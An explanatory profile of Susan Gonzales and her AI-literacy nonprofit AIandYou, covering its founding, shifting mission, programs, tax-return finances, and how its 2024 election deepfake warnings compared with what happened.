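# Susan Gonzales and AIandYou: A Nonprofit for AI Literacy in Marginalized Communities

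## Who is Susan Gonzales, and why did she found AIandYou?

AIandYou is a small nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area that explains artificial intelligence (AI) in plain English and Spanish, at first mainly to people of color and women. Susan Gonzales, a former policy executive at Facebook, launched it in 2019 and is its chief executive.

AIandYou teaches AI literacy, which its press release *A multicultural campaign to educate voters about misinformation* (2023) defines as "a basic understanding of AI." In AIandYou's *AI and Seniors simplifies complex AI concepts and explain practical applications* (2025), Gonzales added a purpose, saying that people should know the basics so that they can bring safe AI tools into their lives. They don't need to write code or follow any mathematics. In Latina to Latina's *Why Susan Gonzales Wants You to Understand Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview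 from July 2023, she illustrated the basics with two everyday examples of AI, logging in with one's face and shopping sites that suggest what a customer might like. She also compared AI to a bakery, where customers see the pastries but never the recipes. The recipes are the algorithms, the instructions that tell a computer what to do.

The AI divide is the gap between people who understand and benefit from AI and people who don't. *The AI Generation*, from the United Nations' regional information centre (UNRIC), uses the term broadly to cover unequal access, benefits and opportunities across regions, communities and income groups. Gonzales tends to emphasize knowledge. The blurb for her 2025 talk, PowerToFly's *Closing the AI Divide*, describes a knowledge gap that could widen into a digital divide. The summary of her episode of *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast from EqualAI, a nonprofit on whose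 board she has sat, presents basic literacy as the way to prevent the divide. The difference matters because free lessons can do a lot for people who fall behind because they don't know what AI is, but much less for those held back by cost or poor internet access.

### From Washington to Facebook

Gonzales comes from public affairs and has spent her career helping companies and communities understand each other. By her own account, she was finishing business school in San Diego when a Latina she had met, whom she has not named, offered her a job in Washington. According to Comcast (2005), the cable company she worked for at the time, her jobs before about 2003 included special assistant for public affairs at the Department of Health and Human Services and public affairs work for Levi Strauss and several Bay Area technology firms. She spent two and a half years at Comcast as regional senior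 director of communications in Northern California, where she was the company's spokesperson, ran its community outreach and promoted new products such as high-definition television and video on demand.

Comcast promoted her to corporate senior director of government affairs in October 2005 (on the 24th, according to SourceWatch's *Susan Gonzales*) and moved her from Sacramento to Washington. There she joined the federal lobbying team and led the company's diversity initiatives, working with elected officials, community leaders and minority organisations.

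While at Comcast, Gonzales also joined the commission Congress set up to study a national museum of Latino art, culture and history. The evidence is a first-person Comcast post, *A Night at the National Museum of the American Latino*. It has no byline, but its writer was elected first vice chair, which fits Gonzales's later biographies. The actress Eva Longoria, one of the commission's 23 members, was later on AIandYou's first board.

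Gonzales traces her commitment to her father, who grew up in West Texas. He could go to school only until sixth grade because of his Mexican descent, and he was beaten for speaking Spanish. He later told her that since a Latina had helped her get to Washington, her job was to pull up four others. Alicia Menendez, the host of Latina to Latina, told listeners that she was one of the people Gonzales had pulled up. Menendez was working at a nonprofit and wanted to get into media, and Gonzales found her on-camera work at Comcast. Her first-hand testimony has some value, but the best source for the founding story is therefore a conversation between friends, in which the host had little reason to push back.

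Gonzales then joined Facebook, where she worked in external affairs at the Washington office from August 2011 until the company made her head of community engagement, as Adweek's *Facebook hires and departures* reported. She told TheBridge, a network for people in technology and politics, that she had created Community Engagement at Facebook, a job in which she dealt with diverse communities, elected officials, influencers and the company's leadership. In the same interview, she recalled that her head spun when she moved from Washington to Silicon Valley. She thought innovators could teach regulators to move faster and learn the value of experience from them.

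Sources differ on how long she stayed at Facebook. She told TheBridge five years, and LULAC's *Susan Gonzales*, a 2022 biography on the site of the League of United Latin American Citizens, gives the same figure. But PowerToFly's *Susan Gonzales*, a newer biography, gives 2019 as the year she left, more than seven years after she started in August 2011. The five years may cover only her community engagement job, which would reconcile the dates, but no source confirms this.

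### Blind users, a "chasm" and a resignation

Gonzales told Latina to Latina that she got the idea for AIandYou while working on policy issues with Facebook's accessibility team, which was one person at the time. She learned that AI was letting blind people use the platform, and thought it might do as much for other groups that technology tends to leave out, including women and people of color.

Blind users benefited because Facebook had built the technology into its product, and presumably nobody had to teach them what an algorithm was first. The more natural lesson would be to press companies for better products, rather than to found an education nonprofit. Gonzales explained the need for education with the example of a small business owner who manages everything from a phone. There is very likely a new AI tool that would make this owner's marketing more effective, but she argued that the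 owner won't look for it without some basic idea of what such tools are, and so communities that lack this knowledge won't adopt the tools. Her argument works well for tools that people choose for themselves, but less well for AI that a company or an agency uses on them without asking. Understanding that AI may help a person protest, but it won't give them a choice.

When asked what educated Latinas should do about AI, Gonzales offered some modest advice, starting with online safety. She told listeners to open the cookie settings on every new website and turn off all but the strictly required cookies. She does this herself because it gives her some control over what others can learn about her.

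AIandYou's press releases give a shorter account of the founding that leaves out the blind users. The October 2023 release says Gonzales launched the organisation when she "identified the chasm between the AI industry and the marginalized". AIandYou's *Nonprofit Partners with Top National Community Organizations* (2024) has nearly the same sentence and adds that she wanted to address low awareness of AI in these communities. This account is compatible with the story about the blind users, which is about what excluded groups stand to gain, while the releases describe how far they are from gaining it. Neither release gives figures on awareness in 2019, so the claim of a chasm rests on Gonzales's judgement alone, although her years in community outreach left her well placed to make it.

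Biographies of Gonzales give a tidier account of why she left Facebook than she does. According to the one on PowerToFly, which runs career summits, she left her job in 2019 to launch AIandYou. She told Menendez, "I quit Facebook because I just had it." Her reasons included the commute and a cycle of performance reviews in which she heard that her emails were too short or too curt and that she was too abrupt. She would make an effort to be charming for six months, get a better review, then go back to her usual manner and hear the complaints again. She never objected at the time, and she came to dread the reviews. She said she will never use the words "my boss" again.

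All of this is consistent with the story about the blind users, since she could have been sick of her job and still taken a good idea from it. But it makes it unlikely that she left Facebook solely to found a nonprofit. She also told TheBridge that AIandYou was her current job while describing her work as consulting, which supports the same conclusion.

### The first organisation

By the end of 2020, AIandYou had a board and a set of aims, and an outside technology company, Plus Three, did much of the work. Plus Three's *Artificial Intelligence, Communities of Color, and You* (2020), a post dated 22 December, describes the organisation at that stage. Plus Three called Gonzales "a dear friend of ours" and described itself as a jack of all trades. It handled design, content, video and marketing, and used its own software to keep track of content and members. Its staff searched the web for news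 about AI and rewrote it as short, easy-to-read summaries. They also produced Community Conversations, a series of recorded talks between leaders in the field.

The board had three members besides Gonzales:

- Nicole DeLeon, an attorney
- Alicia C. Aguirre, a city councilwoman
- Eva Longoria, the actress and philanthropist

At least part of the board came from Gonzales's own circle. She and Longoria had served on the museum commission together, and Gonzales has sat on the board of the Eva Longoria Foundation. The other directors did not run AIandYou day to day. Its tax return for 2021, which Intellispect has published in summary, lists Gonzales as working 40 hours a week and each of the other directors a tenth of an hour. A fourth outside director, A. Shuanise Washington, had joined by then.

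The same return confirms that the organisation relied heavily on outsiders. It spent $110,630 that year on professional fees and contractors and $32,666 on pay, all of which went to Gonzales. The summary does not name the contractors, but Plus Three was still working for AIandYou three years later, when it was paid $108,000 for consulting and fundraising, according to the 2024 tax data on Siviq.

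AIandYou always gives 2019 as its founding date, but other sources suggest that the nonprofit was formed later. Plus Three wrote in December 2020 that it had recently begun helping "to build an organization", and the tax data list 2021 as the year of formation. A directory entry under the name *AI AND YOU ORG SUSAN GONZALES SOLE MBR* dates the federal tax-exemption ruling to March 2021. AIandYou's 2021 return reported only startup administration and fundraising as activities, even though it had produced videos and news summaries the year before. "Sole mbr" probably stands for "sole member", the usual term for the single owner of a limited liability company. If so, Gonzales most likely began on her own in 2019 and turned the project into a charity about two years later. The 2019 date would then mark the start of her work rather than the start of the nonprofit.

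AIandYou initially aimed to do more than teach. It wanted a global dialogue between AI leaders and diverse communities that would help communities prepare for AI's local effects and use AI to grow stronger, and help both sides find ways to reduce bias. Plus Three wrote about places where automation was destroying jobs and local economies, and the fear this caused, but also about the good AI might do in medical diagnosis or the fight against climate change. Half of this program was a message to the industry. Gonzales had made the same point to TheBridge, warning that technology would keep producing unintended discrimination without diverse people at every level, from the coders to the leadership.

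### Whom the mission names

AIandYou has since changed the audience in its mission statement twice. Until about 2022, the audience was "communities of color". The phrase appears in the title of Plus Three's post and in two biographies on LULAC's site, the 2022 one and *Susan Gonzales, CEO, AIandYou* from 2021. In the 2021 biography, the mission is to educate these communities about AI and equip them "to take action". The description of AIandYou's own podcast also uses the phrase and adds the aim of highlighting the work of diverse AI leaders.

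The next term was "marginalized communities", which is broader and includes women of any color. Brookings' *Susan Gonzales*, her author biography at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says AIandYou teaches these communities about AI "and new technologies including cryptocurrency, NFTs and the metaverse". (NFTs, or non-fungible tokens, are tradable digital certificates of ownership, and the metaverse is a name for shared virtual worlds.) The biography is undated, but it calls her former employer Meta, the name Facebook's parent company took in October 2021. By the October 2023 release, the mission covered only the benefits and risks of AI but still referred to "marginalized communities". LULAC's *Susan Gonzales* used the same term in 2024, when she was serving on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President.

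The mission statements of 2023 and 2024 also omit the dialogue with AI leaders and the search for ways to reduce bias, both prominent in 2020, and keep only public education.

AIandYou changed its stated audience for the second time in January 2025. In *Breaking Barriers*, a release about materials for teachers and students, the organisation "aims to educate marginalized communities" about the benefits, challenges and risks of AI. In the release of 27 January 2025, which announced a program for seniors, AIandYou kept the rest of that sentence but replaced "marginalized communities" with "ordinary people". It also changed the founding story to match. The chasm that Gonzales saw in 2019 was now between "the AI ecosystem and ordinary people", and she was described as a former tech executive, with no mention of Facebook.

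AIandYou continued to use the older wording alongside the new. Three days later, AIandYou (2025) announced two new directors, Katherine Heller of Google Research and the data scientist Brandeis Marshall. That release opens with "marginalized communities", quotes Heller on educating "ordinary people" and closes with a mission of "making AI literacy accessible to all". In its tax return for 2024, which it must have filed after that year ended, AIandYou still gave its mission as educating marginalized communities. The new phrase may therefore reflect a change in how AIandYou addressed the public more than in whom it meant to reach. AIandYou does not explain the new wording in any of these releases, nor does Gonzales in her interviews or biographies.

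There is little evidence for 2026. The World Economic Forum's page *AI and You*, which was online that year, still used the phrase "communities of color", but its text is almost word for word the old podcast description, so the phrase looks left over from then rather than a return to the first mission. Gonzales's PowerToFly biography, which mentions a 2025 award, is a better guide to her recent usage. According to it, AI literacy has to stay rooted in the needs of "ordinary people".

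## What does AIandYou offer, who supports it and how many people does it reach?

AIandYou offers free lessons about AI on its website, mostly explainer videos with glossaries and answers to common questions. It has also produced a podcast and held public events. It earns nothing from its programs and relies on donations, which totaled $805,500 in 2024. According to Gonzales's biography, AIandYou has served thousands of people, but neither its press releases nor its tax returns contain a count.

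### From interviews to lessons

Besides the recorded talks of 2020, AIandYou produced a podcast in which Gonzales interviewed people who work on AI about what AIandYou called "the good, the bad, and the ugly" of the technology. AIandYou described the intended listeners as communities of color, a term it used until about 2022, so the podcast probably dates from its first years. It ran to at least 13 episodes. The listing is in English, with no sign of a Spanish edition.

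Episodes 8 to 13 had these guests:

- Hal Daumé III, of Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, on how machines learn and why diversity matters in AI
- Michael Akinwumi, of the National Fair Housing Alliance, on bias in housing and mortgage lending
- Heather Dowdy, who works on Microsoft's grants for accessible technology and whose parents are both deaf, on AI and disability
- a doctoral student at Berkeley, on AI in agriculture and how to start a career in AI
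- Rhonda Allen, head of /dev/color, which supports Black software engineers, on diversity in organisations
- Alejandro Roark, of the Hispanic Technology & Telecommunications Partnership, on how to push for inclusive policies

Several of these episodes dealt with AI that other people build and use on the public. Mortgage applicants, for example, don't choose the lender's software, but an episode on lending bias may help them recognize unfair treatment and complain about it. AIandYou's later announcements focus on using AI safely, and the ones for teachers and for seniors don't mention bias, though the videos themselves may still cover it. The announcements and AIandYou's mission statements suggest that it now spends less time on how the industry should change and more on how individuals should adapt.

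By January 2025 AIandYou's website listed lessons called AI Basics, AI and Small Businesses, and AI and the Workforce, without launch dates or descriptions. The best clue to their content is EqualAI's podcast, where Gonzales emphasized overcoming fear, building basic knowledge and understanding how AI affects jobs and small businesses. It is unclear whether the small business lesson teaches owners to use a particular marketing tool or only explains that such tools exist. The difference matters because an owner who runs everything from a phone probably has little time to work out how to use a tool alone. PowerToFly calls AIandYou's learning platform bilingual, so the lessons are probably available in English and Spanish.

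### A town hall and the lessons for teachers

In April 2024, AIandYou released a program for educators and students. It grew out of "AI in the Community", a town hall hosted by AIandYou and attended by Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California. Educators at the event said they were apprehensive about generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) and wanted to learn more about its place in education. AIandYou responded with explainer videos, glossaries, frequently asked questions and a selection of news articles, all free and in English and Spanish.

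The materials address two common worries among teachers, misinformation and plagiarism, and also aim to make teachers curious about the technology. The materials for students emphasize safe use. AIandYou did not mention lesson plans, training sessions or advice on grading work that students may have written with a chatbot. A glossary can reassure a nervous teacher, but a teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay needs more specific guidance.

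AIandYou did not give the town hall's date, place or attendance, or say what Lieu contributed. Still, the story shows that AIandYou made something because its audience asked for it, which is good evidence of a real need, at least among the teachers who attended.

The release also quotes Alicia Aguirre, a professor at Cañada College in San Mateo County, who called bilingual content critical and planned to share it with colleagues and students. The release identifies her only as a professor, but AIandYou's treasurer has the same name and is very likely the same person. Her support is therefore probably that of a director rather than an outside teacher.

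Other events are harder to document, as AIandYou's releases regularly mention community AI events without listing them. PowerToFly refers to "AI-101 training" around the country. Gonzales also appears at other organisations' events, such as a fireside chat that PowerToFly hosted in 2025.

### AI and Seniors

AI and Seniors, which AIandYou announced in January 2025, is its latest program with a documented launch. It consists of a two-part video series, a glossary, frequently asked questions and selected resources for older people. The videos cover staying in touch with family and friends, using AI tools to look for a job, and health monitoring that can alert medical staff in an emergency. The statistics in the announcement are about Americans aged 50 and over, many of whom still work, which may explain why the videos cover job searches.

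According to those statistics, nearly 90% of this group own a smartphone, yet 60% are unsure about AI's impact and nearly half know someone who has been scammed. AIandYou did not name the source of the figures. They fit its argument that many older people already use AI, through voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa for example, without fully realizing it. Gonzales said seniors need to know about the risk of AI-enabled scams.

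She also said that the materials should let seniors use AI tools "confidently". Seniors who feel at ease with AI after two videos may be more willing to try a useful tool, but also more willing to trust a cloned voice on the telephone. Whether the program helps them depends on how well it teaches them when to be suspicious.

The announcement doesn't specify a language, unlike the one for educators, which has English and Spanish in its subtitle.

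When Katherine Heller and Brandeis Marshall joined AIandYou's board, Gonzales said in the nonprofit's announcement that their expertise would be invaluable "as we expand our resources and reach".

### Pastries, recipes and cookies

Gonzales's interview on Latina to Latina is the best available example of her teaching. When the host asked how most people come across AI, she started with unlocking a device with your face, which many listeners had done that morning, and then mentioned shopping suggestions. She then brought in the bakery and its hidden recipes, and used the word "algorithms" only at the end.

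This order works well for beginners because the technical word comes last, when the listener already has a picture of what it means, and nobody has to admit to not knowing it. The comparison also shows that someone has arranged what appears on a screen, which people often don't realize.

However, a listener who took the bakery comparison literally might expect a bank to be able to look up the rule that led it to reject a loan application. Anyone can read a baker's recipe, but systems that recognize faces or write text mostly learn from huge numbers of examples, and even their makers often can't identify the rule behind a particular result. The comparison also leaves out the ingredients, which correspond to the data and are the source of much of the bias in AI. A second lesson could easily add this, and the podcast episodes on machine learning and on lending also cover it.

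Later in the interview, Gonzales advised listeners on what they could do, starting with switching off all but the required cookies. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, and some let advertisers follow a person from site to site. To switch them off, a visitor first has to find what she called the "teeny tiny little option" for managing them.

She connected this to AI by explaining that AI lets companies learn a lot about people. She also said it can help, and mentioned heart disease and a recent mammogram that an acquaintance had told her was "all AI now."

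The advice is sound and takes a few seconds to follow. It reduces the data available to advertising systems, but a shop can still record what a customer does while logged in, and cookie settings don't affect the software an employer or lender uses. It is really a lesson in online privacy, which suits an introductory course because privacy is one of the few areas where ordinary users can turn something off themselves.

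### How AIandYou adapts its lessons

AIandYou adapts its material to its audiences mainly by offering Spanish versions, using plain words and choosing topics for particular groups, such as scams for seniors or plagiarism for teachers. The podcast added guests from the communities it addressed. For its 2024 election campaign, AIandYou also worked through national community organisations, whose members may trust them more than an unfamiliar website.

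It is unclear how much AIandYou adapts its lessons for different audiences. It doesn't say whether it writes the Spanish lessons from scratch or translates them from English, or whether Spanish speakers try them out first. This can matter a lot, because a translated glossary may be accurate but use examples that mean little to its readers. The announcements also don't describe separate lessons for Black, Asian American or Native American audiences, although AIandYou set out to serve people of color in general. Most of the later lessons address people by age or occupation, and would suit a white retiree or teacher equally well.

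### The money

US charities report their finances to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year on Form 990 or a shorter version of it. The figures below come from copies of AIandYou's returns on Siviq and Intellispect. The 2022 amounts for spending and net assets are calculated from the 2021 and 2023 returns.

| Year | Donations and grants | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
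| 2021 | $187,069 | $144,593 | $42,485 |
| 2022 | $425,550 | about $439,000 | about $29,000 |
| 2023 | $330,000 | $313,557 | $45,617 |
| 2024 | $805,500 | $534,394 | $316,766 |

501c3Lookup, a directory of US charities, lists nearly the same income for 2022, $425,579, including a few dollars of interest. AIandYou had little money in reserve until the end of 2023, when its reserves would have covered less than two months of spending. A year later, they would have covered about seven months.

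In 2024 about 70% of spending went to programs, 16% to management and 14% to fundraising. The program share includes half of Gonzales's pay. The largest costs were:

- $168,269 for Gonzales, the only employee
- $116,883 for content creation
- $107,655 for consulting and contract services
- $65,180 for advertising

Gonzales's pay was $121,000 in 2023, according to LucidoData, which compares salaries at nonprofits. It places her 2024 pay between the median and the 75th percentile for chief executives of similar Californian organisations. Her pay made up 31% of AIandYou's spending, compared with a median of 10% for the top earner at such organisations, but a high share is expected when an organisation has only one employee. The independent directors approve her pay.

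AIandYou spent very little on in-person teaching. Travel, conferences and meetings for its programs cost less than $10,000 in 2024, under 3% of program spending. Partners may have provided rooms and speakers for free, but AIandYou spent the great majority of its own money on making and promoting content.

The names of most donors are not public. The law allows charities like AIandYou to withhold them, and Siviq's copy of the return has them blanked out. Apart from the backers of the election campaign, the only named funder in the tax data is the Global Philanthropy Foundation of Santa Monica, which gave $16,000 for program support, less than 1% of the $1.75 million that AIandYou raised from 2021 to 2024.

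The 2024 return shows that the money came mostly from large donors. To measure how broadly the public supports a charity, the IRS counts each private donor's gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support, a limit of about $35,000 for AIandYou over the four years. The portions of gifts above that limit added up to $1.21 million, or 69% of everything it raised, so no more than 15 donors can have given more than the limit. They must be individuals, companies or private foundations, because the limit doesn't apply to government bodies or to charities with broad public support. The return records no government grants.

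This concentration will matter more as AIandYou gets older. About 31% of its support counted as public, and a charity of its kind normally needs a third, or must pass a looser test with more conditions. New charities are exempt for their first five years, and AIandYou used that exemption in 2024. More small donors would make its position safer.

No outside accountant audited or reviewed the 2024 accounts. California requires audits only of charities with revenue of $2 million or more, so this is normal for an organisation of AIandYou's size.

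Brookings lists Gonzales as a board member of the Eva Longoria Foundation, the Sheryl Sandberg/Dave Goldberg Foundation and LeanIn.org, the women's organisation founded by Sandberg, a former Facebook executive. Longoria sits on AIandYou's board. The tax data don't show whether any of these organisations has given AIandYou money.

### How many people?

The main claim about reach is in Gonzales's biography on PowerToFly, which credits her with offering a bilingual platform and introductory training to "thousands of individuals across the U.S." The blurb for her 2025 talk on PowerToFly says "thousands of everyday people", which is almost certainly the same claim reworded. Neither cites a source.

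The figure of thousands is believable, since a website can easily collect that many visitors over several years, especially with $65,180 of advertising in a single year. But the biography combines the platform with the training, and people who were offered a lesson didn't necessarily take it. The thousands might include people who spent ten seconds on a glossary as well as those who sat through a whole workshop. The biography also dates this work to "long before AI was a household term", which presumably means before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. AIandYou was very small then, and its 2021 return reported only startup administration and fundraising.

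The IRS asks charities to describe their achievements on their tax returns with measures such as the number of people served. In 2024 AIandYou reported $373,291 in program spending and wrote only that it had educated marginalized communities about the benefits and risks of AI, without saying how many people it had served.

A count of the people reached would let readers judge value for money. AIandYou spent about $1.43 million from 2021 to 2024, including the election campaign. If it reached 5,000 people, it spent roughly $290 on each, which is a lot for a video and a glossary but reasonable for a good course. If it reached 50,000, it spent under $30 on each.

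Even an exact count wouldn't show whether anyone had learned something. AIandYou's releases and returns contain no test results or follow-up surveys, though simple ones would be inexpensive. The nonprofit could ask viewers of AI and Seniors to sort real messages from scams before and after the videos, or ask people a month after a workshop whether they still switch off cookies. It would also help to know who the viewers are, because free online lessons tend to attract people who are already curious about AI, and AIandYou is meant for people who aren't. If most viewers were already curious, even a large audience would do little to close the AI divide.

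PowerToFly reports that Women in AI, an international organisation, named Gonzales AI Social Impact Leader of the Year for North America in 2025. The award is a sign of her standing among people who work on AI, not among the people AIandYou is trying to teach.

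## What did the 2024 election campaign teach, and was its warning right?

Before the 2024 election, AIandYou taught women and voters of color how people can use AI to create and target misinformation. Gonzales expected deepfakes (realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI) to be the main tool of deception that year. Deepfakes played a small part, but political groups spent heavily on AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms.

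### The campaign

On 3 October 2023, AIandYou announced what it called the nation's first public awareness campaign on AI and the 2024 election. It offered videos, glossaries and news in English and Spanish, and planned public events and advertising. It prioritized women and young people of color because it believed their strong influence on recent elections made them "ideal targets for misinformation".

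Politico reported that AIandYou was also developing AI-generated ads, according to *Latina-Led Nonprofit Launches AI & The 2024 Election Public Awareness Campaign* (Keenan, 2023). One ad might have shown President Biden saying something he had never said, with a message explaining that the video was fake and directing viewers to AIandYou.

The second step was "Behind the Headlines", which AIandYou launched on 19 March 2024 and planned to run through Election Day. Its first explainer video had an AI-generated voiceover, which demonstrated how easy deepfakes are to make without putting words in a candidate's mouth. The campaign addressed women and Black and Hispanic voters through social media, webinars, community events and advertisements. It had three messages:

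- AI can spread highly personalized messages in real time.
- People can spread misleading deepfakes without facing repercussions.
- Misinformation made with AI can affect an individual's vote.

The partners were LeanIn.Org, the voter-turnout group Voto Latino, and the Spanish-language broadcaster TelevisaUnivision. Gonzales has sat on LeanIn.Org's board. TelevisaUnivision and the Latino Community Foundation also backed the campaign. AIandYou did not disclose what each partner did or how much the backers gave. TelevisaUnivision could have reached far more Spanish speakers than AIandYou's website, but it is unclear whether it broadcast any of the videos.

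All three messages are warnings. They may make a voter more careful, but none of them explains how to check a suspicious video.

### What Gonzales predicted

Gonzales had explained her reasoning in August 2023 in Marketplace's *The dangers of AI in the 2024 elections*. She expected campaign videos that spread lies about a candidate, phone calls in a candidate's voice and personalized fundraising letters. She said making a deepfake used to require coding skills, but now anyone could do it on a laptop at home.

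She also expected campaigns to use AI to process voters' preferences, "pain points" and the emotions in their social media posts. They could then tailor messages, true or false, to undecided, independent and new voters, who might decide a close election. She said there were "no rules, regulations or consequences" for creating false information during the campaign, and that nobody should expect any before the election. In her view, voters would have to research the issues themselves, so the election would "come down to AI literacy".

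Shortly before the vote, Gonzales warned in Axios' *How Latinos can avoid election misinformation* that Latinos were a prime target for misinformation meant to sway their votes or keep them at home. For example, someone might post a realistic image of a fire at a polling station. Misinformation could also spread confusion about the count after the polls closed. She advised Latino voters to be especially wary of social media and to interact only with trusted sources.

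### Were there no rules?

Some states had laws against election deepfakes before the 2024 campaign. Montana Legislature's *Statutes Governing the Use of AI in Elections and Campaigns* (2024) lists laws that California and Texas passed in 2019. Texas banned deepfake videos meant to harm a candidate or influence an election in the last 30 days before the vote, with a penalty of up to a year in prison. California required a disclosure on deceptive media about candidates in the last 60 days. Minnesota and Washington state followed with laws that took effect in 2023, according to MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws (Manipulated Media)*.

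Gonzales was closer to the truth about the states likely to decide the presidency. None of the seven usual battlegrounds had a deepfake law when she spoke, although Wisconsin had banned false representations of candidates since 1973. But she was too pessimistic about how fast lawmakers could move. Michigan passed a law later in 2023, and 13 more states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, did so by mid-July 2024. Georgia, Nevada, North Carolina and Pennsylvania still had no such law on Election Day.

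Federal election law already barred candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party in a damaging way, and barred anyone from posing as a candidate or party to raise money. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules for AI because, in its view, existing law applies whatever the technology, as FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains. An independent group that fakes a candidate's voice without asking for money appears to fall outside both bans, so Gonzales had found a gap in the law.

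Regulators acted faster on telephone calls. In January 2024, a robocall using a cloned Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled within weeks that the law on "artificial" voices in calls covers AI-generated ones. A law firm's client alert, *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), pointed out that such robocalls remain legal within the limits that apply to any prerecorded call, although the headline on the FCC's (2024) announcement called them illegal. The commission also fined the man responsible $6 million under its rules on caller ID.

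The state laws had less visible effect. Larkin (2025) compared 18 of them in *Regulating Election Deepfakes* and called them largely symbolic, with no apparent prosecutions in the 2024 elections. A law can deter people without a prosecution, but R Street Institute's *AI and elections* describes that effect as nearly impossible to measure while the laws are so new. A federal court also struck down California's stricter 2024 ban as a violation of free speech. So "no consequences" was legally wrong, but it fairly described what most people who made political deepfakes could expect.

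Gonzales also said that without regulation, technology companies would leave the election "a free for all". But several companies set their own limits, which Tuquero (2024) reviewed in *'Not the AI election'* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Meta made advertisers disclose AI in political ads, and OpenAI banned the use of its tools for political campaigns. Both companies said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. These limits were incomplete, since ChatGPT still wrote messages aimed at specific voters when the Washington Post tested it.

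### The flood that didn't arrive

Gonzales was right about how easy deepfakes had become to make. The Biden robocall came five months after she predicted fake calls from candidates, and the New Orleans street magician who made the audio said it had taken him 20 minutes and cost $1.

Gonzales was wrong about how much deepfakes would matter. In the Marketplace interview she called them the most prevalent tool for misinformation in the election, but Tuquero concluded that the expected avalanche of AI misinformation "never materialized". Viral falsehoods about ballots and voting machines mostly relied on plain text, ordinary video and images taken out of context. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated on elections, politics and social topics. Satire was the largest group in a database of political deepfakes built by Purdue University researchers.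 One of them, Daniel Schiff, said there had been no massive last-minute campaign to mislead voters about polling places, the danger Gonzales had described to Axios.

Her prediction about tailored messages is harder to judge. The Washington Post's test showed that the tools could write them, but PolitiFact's review has no figures on how often campaigns sent them or whether they changed anyone's vote.

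The warnings may have worked. Schiff thinks public awareness efforts mattered, along with bans and deepfake detection, and AIandYou's campaign was one such effort, although he didn't mention it. Paul Barrett of New York University offered a simpler explanation, that people didn't need generative AI to mislead voters. Barrett's explanation is more convincing because false stories continued to spread widely without AI. If voters had become much better at spotting deception, the older tricks should have worked less well too.

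The evidence on Spanish-speaking voters is similar. Laura Zommer co-founded Factchequeado, which checks claims circulating in Spanish in the United States. A week before the election, Zommer wrote in *Electoral Disinformation, But No AI Revolution Ahead of the US Election* (2024) that her team had found fewer deepfake videos and manipulated audio clips of the presidential candidates than it had feared. The leading falsehood was the old claim that ineligible people were voting. She was most worried about fake audio on WhatsApp, which is hard for outsiders to monitor.

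Some observers had feared that platforms would neglect falsehoods in Spanish. *Analysis of Spanish-Language Disinformation in the 2024 US Election* (Hernández-Echevarría, Zommer and Hendrix, 2025) tracked posts that fact-checkers had already debunked in the last four months of the campaign. The platforms took visible action on only 45% of them. The response to Spanish posts depended heavily on the platform. Facebook acted on 80% of the Spanish posts and 46% of the English ones, while X acted on 15% of the Spanish posts and 28% of the English ones.

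AIandYou may have picked the wrong age group by giving priority to young people in its campaign. It did not announce its program for seniors until after the election. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) polled 3,000 Latino adults in September 2024, and its report *Latinos & Misinformation* says that 66% rejected false claims or were unsure about them. Among men, 25% of those under 30 belonged to groups that tended to accept misinformation, compared with 45% of those 65 and over. The figures for women were 28% and 39%. AIandYou had better grounds for using Spanish, since an earlier DDIA study, described by NBCU Academy, found that Latinos who mainly speak Spanish were less inclined to dismiss false claims than those who mainly speak English.

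### Smaller harms

In *What Role Did AI Play in the 2024 U.S. Election?* (2024), Partnership on AI accepts that the overall impact may have been minimal but argues that AI content caused confusion and distrust. Its examples include the Biden robocall, a fake video of Kamala Harris rambling that had more than four million views, and fake pictures of Donald Trump posing with Black voters. These pictures targeted one of the communities AIandYou wanted to reach. The video's view count doesn't show how many people it fooled, however, and Partnership on AI thinks the robocall probably had no effect on the primary.

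Other fakes were meant to make money. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘New pandemic’* describes Spanish-language videos in which a faked presenter promoted government programs that didn't exist. One had over 163,000 views on Facebook before Factchequeado debunked it.

General distrust is better documented, and politicians took advantage of it. Trump claimed that a real photograph of a Harris crowd was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him. This is a problem for AIandYou's approach, because Gonzales told Marketplace that people would not be able to believe "anything we see, read or hear". A voter who takes this literally will more easily accept a politician's claim that a genuine recording is fake. DDIA attributes the skepticism in its poll partly to critical thinking and partly to distrust.

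### Can people learn to spot fakes?

Short lessons can help for a while. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an influential experiment on brief tips for spotting false news, which the National AI Advisory Committee has cited. A later study of cancer news, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, notes that such tips have helped people judge political news in several countries, and that the gains appear to last several weeks. In the cancer news study, however, the tips made people more skeptical of both accurate and inaccurate news.

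Deepfakes need a separate test because spotting a fake picture and spotting a false headline are different skills. For *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 Americans online and randomly assigned them to one of five short lessons or no lesson. Each person then judged 15 images, ten of them fake, and judged a second set two weeks later. The table shows the share of fakes each group identified.

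| Lesson | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| An explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips produced a statistically significant gain, and no lesson had a significant effect after two weeks. About a third of the participants had dropped out by then, so the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit. People who saw the example images recognized 80% of real photographs, compared with 84% in the group without a lesson. That difference may be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out some loss of trust in genuine pictures.

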